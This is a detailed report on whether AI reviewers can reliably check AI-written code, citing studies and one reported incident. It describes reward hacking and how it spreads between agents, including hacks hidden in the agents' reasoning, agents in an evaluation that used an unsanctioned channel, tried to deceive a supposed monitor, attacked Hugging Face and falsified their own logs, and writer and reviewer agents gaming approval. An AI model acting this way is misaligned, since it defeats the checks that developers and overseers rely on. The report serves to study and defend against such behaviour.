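The experiment measures how well different models find errors that Claude planted deliberately. These errors may not resemble the mistakes Claude makes without noticing, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a model overlooks its own accidental ones.

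The scoring is also unreliable. A program matched each finding to the list of planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A comment on the right line could earn credit even if it described a different problem. The keywords were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings and made its reviews look worse than they were.

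Claude's reviews came from an earlier experiment and had no raw outputs to check them against. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The remaining runs varied a great deal, and the three rounds of Claude reviews in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across the possible combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The headline figures are at the top of both ranges. Every mixed pair found more errors than every Claude pair, which is reassuring, but the combinations reuse the same few runs, so they aren't independent repetitions.

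#### Skill matters more than the company

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* that models from different companies can differ greatly in how well they review scientific papers. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A team that chose a weak reviewer for the sake of independence could miss far more errors than the independence helped it catch.

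*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed its own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests then checked the returned program.

| Writer | Passed without review | Passed after review by Claude | Passed after review by GPT-5.5 |
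|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Here the mistakes were the models' own. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 wrong programs, of which Claude repaired 26 and GPT-5.5 itself repaired 21. Claude wrote only 10, and each reviewer repaired 3 of them. The outside reviewer therefore did better only on GPT-5.5's programs, and that may be because Claude is the stronger programmer. GPT-5.5's repairs of its own programs are further evidence that a model can find many of its mistakes on a second look.

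Review by GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse because it broke 13 that had been correct, while Claude broke only 3 when reviewing its own. A merge reviewer usually comments on code instead of rewriting it, but a weaker outside reviewer could still cause similar damage if the agent has to satisfy that reviewer to merge its code.

### Comments on the same product's code

The GitHub data of Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, in which three of four products commented more on their own pull requests, give some evidence against favouritism. The table shows the average number of comments per pull request:

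| Reviewer | Comments on its own product's pull requests | Comments on other products' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

For those three products, the average number of comments was 58% to 65% higher on their own code. But a minority of pull requests with many comments accounts for most of the difference, and the gap for a typical pull request is small or negligible. Even for Amazon Q, which has the largest effect, a random pull request from its own product has more comments than a random one from another product only 27 percentage points more often than it has fewer.

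The two groups of pull requests may also differ in size, programming language and type of project. CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, suggested refactoring in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% of those on Copilot's. So one reviewer's comments can vary a lot with the author even when the reviewer has no code of its own to favour.

The figures also compare products rather than model families. They can't reveal shared blind spots, because a reviewer doesn't comment on faults it doesn't notice.

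## Whether writer and reviewer agents could collude

A reviewer that overlooks the gap in the mobile app has made a mistake. If it noticed the gap but approved the change to help the agent that wrote it, the two agents would be colluding, or acting together to defeat a check. Unlike correlated errors and self-preference, collusion requires cooperation, so it is harder to bring about.

To collude, the writer and reviewer agents would need a shared aim, or a reward that both earn from approval. The reviewer would also need some way to recognise its partner, such as a message or a telltale phrase, and would have to be willing to approve code it knows is bad. The writer could easily put a signal in a pull request, because it controls the code, the comments and the description. It is much harder to establish that a reviewer would knowingly approve bad code, since a record of approvals doesn't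 show what the reviewer knew.

### When both agents earn more from approval

Training can make a reviewer lenient without any agreement between the agents. Suppose a developer trains a writer and a reviewer together, and each earns 10 points whenever the reviewer approves a change. Careful work costs the writer 3 points of effort, and a proper check costs the reviewer 2. A proper check always blocks careless work and never blocks careful work. Each cell gives the writer's points, then the reviewer's:

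| | Reviewer checks the code | Reviewer approves without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Writer works carefully | 7, 8 | 7, 10 |
| Writer works carelessly | 0, −2 | 10, 10 |

The reviewer gets more points by not checking, whatever the writer does. Once the reviewer stops checking, the writer gets more points by working carelessly. Both then get 10 points, the most either can get, and neither needs to know what the other is doing.

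Rewarding the reviewer only for correct verdicts is the obvious fix, but it still gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking if the writer is careful more than 80% of the time. Checking earns 8 points however careful the writer is, while approving everything earns 9 if the writer is careful 90% of the time.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game where accurate feedback has this effect. In each of ten episodes, two copies of a model each solve a task and then judge the other's work. Both remember earlier episodes. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of how it was done. In the main version, messages are too short to carry the log, so an agent that follows the rules must reject. But the game scores each verdict by whether the work was correct, which it was 87% of the time. Accepting all work without the log therefore earns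 an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rules earns 1.3.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, followed the rules at first, but over the ten episodes both agents accepted without the log 65.0% of the time. The agents' private notes suggest how this happened. After the game marked a few rule-following rejections as wrong, an agent would write that it should read the rule more loosely. In earlier runs of the game by Shi and colleagues, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote such a note before they first broke the rule.

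Penalising mistaken approvals helps only if the penalty is very large. If a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty for accepting bad work must exceed about 11 points when 87% of the work is correct, and 36 points when 95% is. Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward based on evidence. Accepting without the log always lost a point, rejecting without it earned nothing, and a correct verdict with the log earned a point. The rate at which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well they performed their own tasks.

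The researchers call the original behaviour collusion, but no reviewer knowingly approved bad work. Each agent broke a rule that left it no way to approve anything, and the work it approved was probably right. A merge reviewer would be under similar pressure if it kept notes on its past reviews and people often overruled its decisions to block a merge.

Joint training can also teach two models the same mistakes. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) examined a system in which one model writes questions and answers from source documents and another learns to answer the questions. The question writer earns a reward when the second model matches its answer on some attempts but not all. Over three rounds of training, the share of comparisons in which both models gave the same wrong answer rose from under 0.5% to 6.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter one.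 Measured agreement also rose, so the training appeared to be working.

Scoring the questions with a separate copy of the second model barely reduced the shared mistakes when that copy was trained on the same documents. When Chen and colleagues used a copy trained on different documents, the shared mistakes fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. So a separate reviewer model can still repeat the writer's errors if both were trained on the same flawed examples.

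The coding equivalent is a model trained to write both programs and their tests. If the reward depends on the pass rate, the model can earn it by writing trivial tests. Nunez (2026) calls this "permissiveness collapse" in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* and proposes rewarding a test only when its results track an independent measure of whether the programs are correct.

### How hacking spreads from one agent to another

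Agents can also pick up reward hacking from one another's work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* studied this by first turning two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, into reward-hacking agents.

The researchers trained each model on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned ways to trick a test program and described these tricks as misaligned. They then trained it on ordinary conversations, leaving out any that mentioned the tricks. Finally, they used GRPO for 500 steps on hard programming-contest problems, rewarding the model mostly for passing tests that the tricks could defeat. The Qwen agent learned to add a file that changed the reported test results, and the Gemma agent learned to end the test program early. The researchers used a stricter checker as the reference standard and to help identify the hacks.

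The researchers then had these agents work with ordinary models through three channels. In one, the receiving model saw up to ten of the hacking agent's solutions to other problems. In another, it could consult a shared memory of past solutions and test results. In the third, the hacking agent wrote a plan in plain language and the receiving model turned it into code. The table gives the rates of hacking with the Qwen agent as the source:

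| Receiving model | Ten example solutions | Shared memory | Plans, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | Not tested |

The first two columns count hacked solutions. The last column counts problems on which the model hacked at least once in up to 16 attempts, so it isn't directly comparable to them.

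The controls make it fairly clear that the hacking came from the source agents. No receiving model hacked more than 2.1% of the time after seeing solutions from a source trained only on the synthetic documents or only with reinforcement learning. With plans from an ordinary Qwen model, no model in the table hacked on more than 1.0% of problems.

The form of the hack mattered. Opus 4.7 hacked 84.9% of the time when the examples showed an extra test file, but only 18.6% of the time with ten examples from the Gemma agent, which used a command that ends the program. This is probably because the command looks out of place, while the test file looks like something a team would reuse. Revision also made hacking more likely. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the Qwen agent's trick on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it could revise, it went on to hack in 24.9% of cases.

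Hacking could even outlast the agent that started it. The researchers built chains in which each model learned from the passing solutions of the one before. They describe the spread of a rare hack with a factor much like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of examples each model sees, θ is the chance that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u is the chance that it passes the tests after seeing none. Hacking grows along the chain if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was about 3.4 when the hacked examples contained comments justifying the hack, and below 1 when they didn't. Those comments became more common and more persuasive as the chain went on.

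Placing a reviewer between the models multiplies R by the ratio of its approval rate for hacks to its approval rate for other passing code. The strict reviewer in the earlier example approves 20% of unsafe changes and 90% of safe ones. If it approved hacks and other passing code at those same rates, it would cut R from 3.4 to about 0.76, so an imperfect reviewer could still stop the spread.

The hacking agents' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their hacks. When the prompt didn't mention hacking, the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks in their reasoning. For Gemma and a Llama model, the figure was nearly 100%, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the reasoning concealed a hack, and it agreed with a human annotator on 93.3% of the 150 cases that both labelled.

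This spread did not require collusion. The receiving models were writing code, not approving it, and they imitated solutions presented in their prompt as having passed the tests. When the researchers asked separate models to review the hacked code, the reviewers blocked most of it, though they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they were also told that all tests had passed. A reviewer that trusts a misleading test result can approve a hack without wanting to help the model that wrote it.

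The researchers designed the experiment to produce hacking agents, so it measures how hacking spreads, not how often it arises. The tasks were short contest problems with tests that were easy to pass without a correct solution.

### Agents that cooperated against a scorer

The best-documented case of AI agents working together against a check comes from July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave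 METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They believed that an AI model would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, and they spent days trying to deceive it, but OpenAI was not using such a model. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them.

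The agents therefore shared an aim, had a way to communicate and were willing to do what they knew was not allowed. But no reviewer took part in the incident. The agents cooperated as peers, and none had the job of deciding whether another's work should pass. An agent assigned to review code may have no reason to want the writer to succeed, and it wouldn't face the impossible task that led these agents to look for a way to cheat.

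The investigation itself gives a little evidence about review. METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying but could not rule it out. They didn't report a comparison with another company's model, so it is impossible to tell whether Sol was lenient towards related models or just bad at judging very long transcripts.

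About 7% of the transcripts also contained small tests in which agents falsified the record of their own actions. An honest reviewer that is rewarded for reading the writer's log could therefore approve bad work because the log is false.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team of agents can produce unsafe software even when none of them is trying to deceive anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, but it couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

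The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. In each arrangement, a coder couldn't finish its part until the reviewer approved it.

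Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points.

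The same thing could happen with the invoices. One agent writes the web page, another maintains the mobile app, and the reviewer correctly finds that the new page matches its task description. Nobody is assigned to check whether a customer's invoices are private everywhere they appear.

This explanation is simpler than collusion, but it doesn't fit every result equally well. On a second task, a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Both tasks also forced a choice between safety and a business goal, so a low safety score reflects the team's priorities more than a fault a reviewer missed. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had information on how safe each program turned out to be, which may have influenced its labels.

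### Telling collusion apart from simpler causes

All the lenient reviews described so far could have happened without any reviewer wanting to help a writer. The reviewer may have shared the writer's blind spots, trusted a misleading test result, done what it was rewarded for or treated the problem as someone else's. Even a review that mentions a fault and approves the code doesn't prove collusion, because the reviewer may have thought the fault too minor to block the change, as often happened in the Django test.

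The sceptic is probably right about most current reviews. But the company's customers are equally exposed whether the reviewer missed the gap or ignored it, and the approval record looks the same in both cases. The cause matters when the company tries to fix the problem. A reviewer from another model family may notice what the first one overlooked, but it could learn the same leniency if its developer also rewards it for approvals.

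Some of the causes are easy to test. The company could show the reviewer the mobile app's code in a new session and ask whether one customer can open another's invoice. If the reviewer still can't find the gap, it has a blind spot. If it finds the gap easily, the company could repeat the original review after telling the reviewer that it is responsible for the whole system. A sharp fall in false approvals would point to diffusion of responsibility.

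To find out whether joint training is the cause, a developer could give the same faulty changes to versions of the reviewer from before and after the training. If the later version is more lenient, the developer could then test it on code from a writer it has never trained with. Equal leniency towards that writer would suggest that the reviewer has learned to approve more code regardless of who wrote it, whereas if it is lenient only towards its training partner, that would suggest it responds to something in that partner's code.

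The reviewer could still be responding to a familiar style rather than colluding. To test this, the developer could rewrite the comments and variable names without changing what the programs do. If the reviewer just prefers the style, removing it should lower approvals of safe and unsafe code alike. If only approvals of unsafe code fall, the original wording may have contained a private signal or just a persuasive excuse. An excuse would probably also work on unrelated reviewers, whereas a private signal would not.

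*Colosseum* (2026) compared how agents behaved with and without a secret channel for exchanging messages, when they had no instructions to collude. For 58% of the models, a pair of agents gained some advantage when it had a secret channel, compared with a control in which all the agents shared one public channel. This is weak evidence, because any gain above zero counted, and chance alone would put about half the models above zero. An AI judge's score rose by a point or more for only 11% of the models.

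The most convincing evidence of collusion would be a reviewer that repeatedly blocks a fault when another agent submits it but approves the same fault from its partner, and can explain the danger when asked in a separate session. Nobody appears to have tested a merge reviewer this way.

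## Measuring whether approval still tracks safe code

A rising approval rate could mean that an agent is writing safer code or that it has become better at satisfying the reviewer. *Bring Receipts* (Grebenyuk, 2026) gives a small example from work on an iPhone app. An AI reviewer flagged 10 of 23 pull requests that fixed bugs. The coding agent then began reviewing each change before opening the pull request, fixing the valid findings and testing again. Since then, the AI reviewer has flagged 1 of 11, for a trivial point.

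Grebenyuk thinks the early review is working, which is plausible, because an agent that fixes real faults before submission leaves less to flag. But both reviewers are AIs and may overlook the same faults. The agent would then fix only the faults that both can detect, and the number of flags would fall faster than the number of faults. With so few pull requests, a drop in flags this large would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

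Grebenyuk also requires the agent to reproduce each bug before fixing it, then supply before-and-after screenshots and, where the logic can be tested, tests that fail without the fix. This is better evidence that the bug is gone than a lack of objections from the AI reviewer. But as Grebenyuk points out, screenshots don't show what else the change affected.

An invented example shows how much the approval rate can conceal. Last month an agent wrote 100 changes, and the reviewer blocked 16. This month it blocks only 4 of 100. (Assume that it never blocks safe changes.)

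| | Last month | This month, if the code improved | This month, if the agent learned what the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes written | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Unsafe changes blocked | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe changes approved | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 96% | 96% |

Approval and correctness can also diverge without any gaming. The AI company Imbue (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus had correctly fixed a colour bug in the web browser qutebrowser. An AI reviewer reasonably asked for more tests, but the weaker agent that responded to the review went beyond the request and broke the fix.

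### OpenAI's comparison with human-written code

OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the model could learn to avoid its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean, direct way to measure this, so they compared the reviewer's performance on pull requests from Codex and from people.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. In the researchers' test on known faults, the reviewer consistently found more faults in human-written code than in Codex's, and reducing its thinking reduced its performance more on Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues judged that the reviewer remained "similarly effective" and that oversight was "not being meaningfully weakened".

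That is a reasonable reading of a seven-point gap, but the share of comments that lead to changes is a poor test for gaming. If Codex learned to hide a fault, the reviewer would post no comment about it, so the fault wouldn't affect the figure. The 36% is also hard to interpret without a matching figure for human-written pull requests. The test on known faults is a better one, but an earlier reviewer had found all of those faults, so the test excludes any that Codex had learned to hide from that reviewer.

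Several ordinary causes could explain why the reviewer did worse on Codex's code:

- **Different tasks.** Developers may give agents different work from what they do themselves. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's, and both size and type of task affect how reviews turn out. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that AI reviewers were less likely to find a bug in a larger change. When the change was itself a bug fix, the odds of finding a new bug were about half those for a change that added a feature.
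- **Harder faults.** If Codex corrects its obvious mistakes before submitting, the remaining ones will be harder to find than a typical human mistake.
- **Shared blind spots.** The writer and reviewer are the same model, so their errors may be correlated even if training never rewarded the writer for hiding anything.
- **Different responses.** Someone who asked Codex for a change may know the code less well than someone who wrote it, and may ignore a correct comment or start again. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. Part of that gap may be about trust rather than the quality of the suggestions.

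Gaming could go unnoticed for other reasons. OpenAI expects the model to improve at writing and reviewing in parallel, so a better reviewer could hide that the writer's faults had become harder to find. Code authors also often use Codex to answer the reviewer's comments, which could raise the share that lead to changes, regardless of the comments' quality.

OpenAI could keep one version of the reviewer fixed and have it review code from successive versions of Codex, all working on the same tasks, with human solutions as a control. If the reviewer caught a shrinking share of the faults in Codex's code while its catch rate on human code held steady, Codex's faults would have become harder for it to find. That could happen because Codex had learned to game the reviewer, or because it had improved and the easy faults had disappeared first. To distinguish the two, OpenAI would also have to count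 the unsafe changes that the reviewer approved, since improvement should reduce that number and gaming should increase it.

### A second reviewer that the agent never has to satisfy

One way to estimate that number is to run a different AI reviewer on approved changes. The agent must never see or train on the second reviewer's findings, because otherwise it can learn to please that reviewer too.

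In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) describes 51 occasions when a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug on 29 of those occasions. This is a good argument for a second review, but it doesn't show that Claude was gaming its own review. Another session of Claude might have found some of the same bugs, and a developer may be more likely to ask for a second opinion on a risky change.

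A trend is more informative than a single count. If the team knows how often the second reviewer catches unsafe changes and how often it raises false alarms, it can estimate the share of approvals that are unsafe:

unsafe share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the second reviewer catches half of the unsafe changes that the first approves, and wrongly flags 4% of the safe ones. If it flags 5% of approved changes in January and 12% in June, the estimated unsafe share rises from about 2% to 17%.

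The estimate depends on the catch rate staying the same. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, three judges that played no part in training became much less accurate on the trained model's answers. If the second reviewer's catch rate had fallen to 25% by June, the true unsafe share would be 38%. A second reviewer is therefore good at exposing tricks that work only on the first, but estimates based on its reviews can be far too low when both reviewers miss the same faults.

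### Planted defects

A team can measure how often a reviewer catches faults by adding known faults to otherwise sound changes, submitting the changes for review, and removing the faults before anything merges. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's security team similarly tries to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers. A person must approve a new reviewer's comments until the team trusts that reviewer.

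If the reviewer catches 48 of 60 planted faults, its catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. Repeating the test can help explain a rise in unsafe approvals. If the reviewer now catches fewer planted faults, it has probably become more lenient. If it catches as many as before, the change is more likely to be in the agent's code.

A stable catch rate on planted faults can be falsely reassuring, because a person chooses which faults to plant, and an agent that has learned the reviewer's blind spots will produce different ones. The reviewer could keep catching 80% of the planted faults while missing most of the agent's. Planting faults like those that have already escaped review makes the test more realistic, but it will always lag behind what the agent learns.

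Past bugs can serve the same purpose. Yang and colleagues built 1,000 review tasks from bugs in 98 open-source repositories. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its top five comments for 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, but for only 64.2% of those found afterwards. A team that tests its reviewer on bugs from old review comments will therefore probably overestimate how well it catches bugs that human reviewers miss.

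Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 additional tasks from two private repositories. Those tasks more often required knowledge of code outside the change, and the models couldn't have seen the repositories in training. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a test set from their own history and repeat the test as models change.

### Held-out tests

*EvilGenie* compared held-out tests with LLM judges and human review on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The researchers gave each agent a folder containing the problem and most of its tests, which the agent could read and edit. They held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and never showed these to the agent.

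They looked for outright cheating, such as storing the answers to the visible tests, and for "heuristic" solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem. They counted a solution as suspicious if it passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI produced 14 such solutions in total. Human review found that seven were cheating, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest mistakes, such as a program that was too slow.

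Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. On problems with sound tests, three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test, because both sets came from the same incomplete collection and neither covered the cases where those solutions fail.

A GPT-5 judge did better, raising 3 false alarms and missing 2 of the 12 known cases across 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. Both misses were on a problem with an incorrect test, where what counted as cheating was debatable. The researchers concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge.

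That conclusion may not hold for a merge gate. The judge's prompt listed the exact kinds of cheating to look for, and nobody had trained the agents to satisfy the judge. An AI reviewer could become less accurate if its approval shapes the agent's training. Held-out tests would remain useful as long as the agent never learned their results.

Human review in *EvilGenie* was better at identifying false alarms than at finding missed cases. People examined 27 flagged or otherwise doubtful cases and only spot-checked the rest, so they could have missed a trick that got past every automatic check. The figures for missed cases are therefore minimums, and they are imprecise because there are only 12 known cases.

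Held-out safety tests also need to include requests that the program should refuse, such as the invalid programs that Anthropic's C compiler accepted. Clinton describes tests at Anthropic that check rules such as "one user can never read another's data", the rule that the invoice page breaks.

### Auditing approved changes

An audit can find faults that no automatic check covers. The team picks approved changes at random, and experts examine each one, running the code where they can.

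If a share p of all approvals is unsafe, the chance that 300 randomly chosen approvals include no unsafe change is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is just under 1%. So if the experts find nothing unsafe in 300 such approvals, the team can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is below about 1%. For an audit of any other large size that finds nothing unsafe, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of changes audited.

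For a team that merges 10,000 changes a month, an unsafe rate just under 1% could still mean almost 100 unsafe changes a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits. If the experts find one unsafe change among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the unsafe rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, a team would need to audit about 2,300 approvals before the increase and another 2,300 after it.

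The calculation also assumes that experts recognise every unsafe change. If they catch only 70%, a clean audit of 300 changes gives a limit of about 1.4%. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to evaluate its reviewer's comments, but Trębacz and colleagues found that even these engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz described several comments that seemed wrong but proved right after an hour of investigation. A team can estimate how many unsafe changes its experts miss by adding some with known faults to the audit, without telling the experts which ones they are or what the AI reviewer decided.

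Random samples contain many trivial changes, so reviewers find more faults for the same effort if they sample risky changes more heavily. Clinton says Anthropic has people review a risk-weighted sample of its automated approvals. The team has to correct for the weighting when it estimates the overall rate of unsafe approvals. Suppose 10% of approvals are high-risk, and experts find 6 unsafe changes among 200 of those and none among 100 low-risk ones. The raw rate is 2%, but the estimate for all approvals is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.3%. This estimate is uncertain because 100 clean audits only show that the unsafe rate among low-risk changes is probably below 3%.

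### Defects found after release

Failures in use can reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, test for or look for in an audit. Wang says the Claude Code team uses the rates of reverts and incidents to limit how far it cuts human review. If either rate rises, the team concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it. OpenAI says fewer of its merged pull requests later need a bug fix, which is encouraging, but it gives no figures.

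Comparisons between automated and human review can be misleading, however, if the two handle different changes. Meta's automated system for reviewing low-risk changes, RADAR, has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes reviewed by RADAR had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

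RADAR only approves changes that already look safe. One of its filters is a model trained to predict which changes will cause incidents, and another excludes sources of automated changes that have caused an incident in the past 60 days. Changes that pass these filters should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. The results are good evidence that Meta's whole process works, but they don't show how much the AI reviewer contributes. Meta could find out by sending a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes.

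Past incidents can also provide a test. Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. This is a demanding test because all of those bugs had reached users. But Anthropic's review agents can use a memory of past incidents, so the estimate may be too high if they had access to it during the test.

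By the time a team discovers a security hole, it may have replaced both the agent and the reviewer. To learn from a late discovery, it has to find the pull request that introduced the hole. Yang and colleagues did this automatically by looking up which earlier pull request had last edited the lines that a bug fix changed or deleted. The method can wrongly pick out a pull request that only tidied the code, so they had an AI model check 1,168 of the matches, and it kept only 736.

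Flaws caused by missing code are harder to trace. The fix for the invoice page might only add an ownership check. This method would then have no changed or deleted line to trace, and the mistaken approval would never count against the reviewer unless someone investigated by hand.

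## Merge pipelines that are harder to game

A security hole may stay open for months before a team traces it to a mistaken approval. Teams can also design their merge pipelines so that an agent gains less from pleasing the reviewer.

Suppose the company in the invoice example asks a coding agent to let customers stay signed in for 30 days. The agent edits the login code and the feature works, but changing a password doesn't sign out devices that are already signed in. A thief who signed in with the old password could keep access for up to a month. No existing test covers this case, so CI passes.

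The pipeline below gives the company several chances to catch the fault. Experiments support some parts of it, while others rest on one company's experience. Nobody appears to have tested the whole pipeline on an agent that gains from approval.

### Keeping the training judge out of the merge gate

If the developer trains the agent on the verdicts of the same reviewer that approves changes to the company's main branch, the agent may learn which login faults that reviewer misses. Using a separate judge in training removes the direct reward for getting those faults past the reviewer.

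OpenAI uses separate checkers for training Codex and for reviewing code, partly because training can tolerate more false alarms. Another reason, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that an agent that over-optimises for its training judge may pick up overly cautious or stylised habits, which frustrate users and make its code harder to review well. They warn that using one checker for both jobs "risks failure in both".

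This is an engineering judgement, because they report no comparison with an agent trained on the merge reviewer itself. Keeping the merge reviewer out of training gives only partial protection. Wong and colleagues found that judges with no part in the training also lost accuracy. And code that the merge reviewer approved can return later as training data.

The developer has to build and maintain a second system. The company using the agent pays nothing extra, but it has to rely on what the developer discloses about how it trained the agent.

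### A new session and a second model

When the agent opens its pull request, the reviewer should start in a new session with the original request, the repository and the finished change, but not the conversation that produced it. This adds almost no overhead and should avoid most of models' leniency towards code from their own session.

A reviewer from another model family may also catch faults that the coding agent's family tends to miss, but the earlier comparisons suggest that a reviewer's skill matters more than who made it. The company could therefore use its best reviewer for every change and add a strong model from another family only for sensitive code. If one change in 20 touches logins, payments or customer data, the second review adds about 5% to the review bill. Letting either reviewer block a change causes more false alarms, which are easier to justify for login code than for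 a settings page.

Both reviewers could still miss the fault, because the code that changes passwords is in a file the agent never edited and nothing in the new lines looks wrong.

### Running the code

A reviewer that can run the program could sign in on two devices, change the password on one and see whether the other stays signed in. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. This is probably why the Qwen team's browser judge worked better as a reward than judges that read code.

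Experience at one company is consistent with this. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines code review at Bashi AI, a London finance start-up where Manji leads a three-person engineering team. The other two engineers both said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. On one agent-built change, an engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine, although CI had passed. Reviews that only confirmed what CI already showed added little. These are two people's recollections, but they describe checks that a reviewer can't do by rereading the diff.

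The pipeline has to run the exact version that will merge. In Farrag's tests, Codex often ran its own corrected program instead of the submitted one. At Bashi AI, a merge script once recorded that four merges had passed their tests when none had, because it read a summary status instead of the required check.

Running the code takes computing time, test accounts and an isolated environment. It also only helps if the reviewer thinks to change the password.

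### Tests that accept wrong answers

Once someone has thought of the two-device check, the company can make it a permanent test. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then ran the project's own tests on them. For 14 of the 49 tasks (28.5%), at least one incorrect patch passed. For nine of these, a patch from the first round passed. For the other five, one passed after the model had seen logs of its failures.

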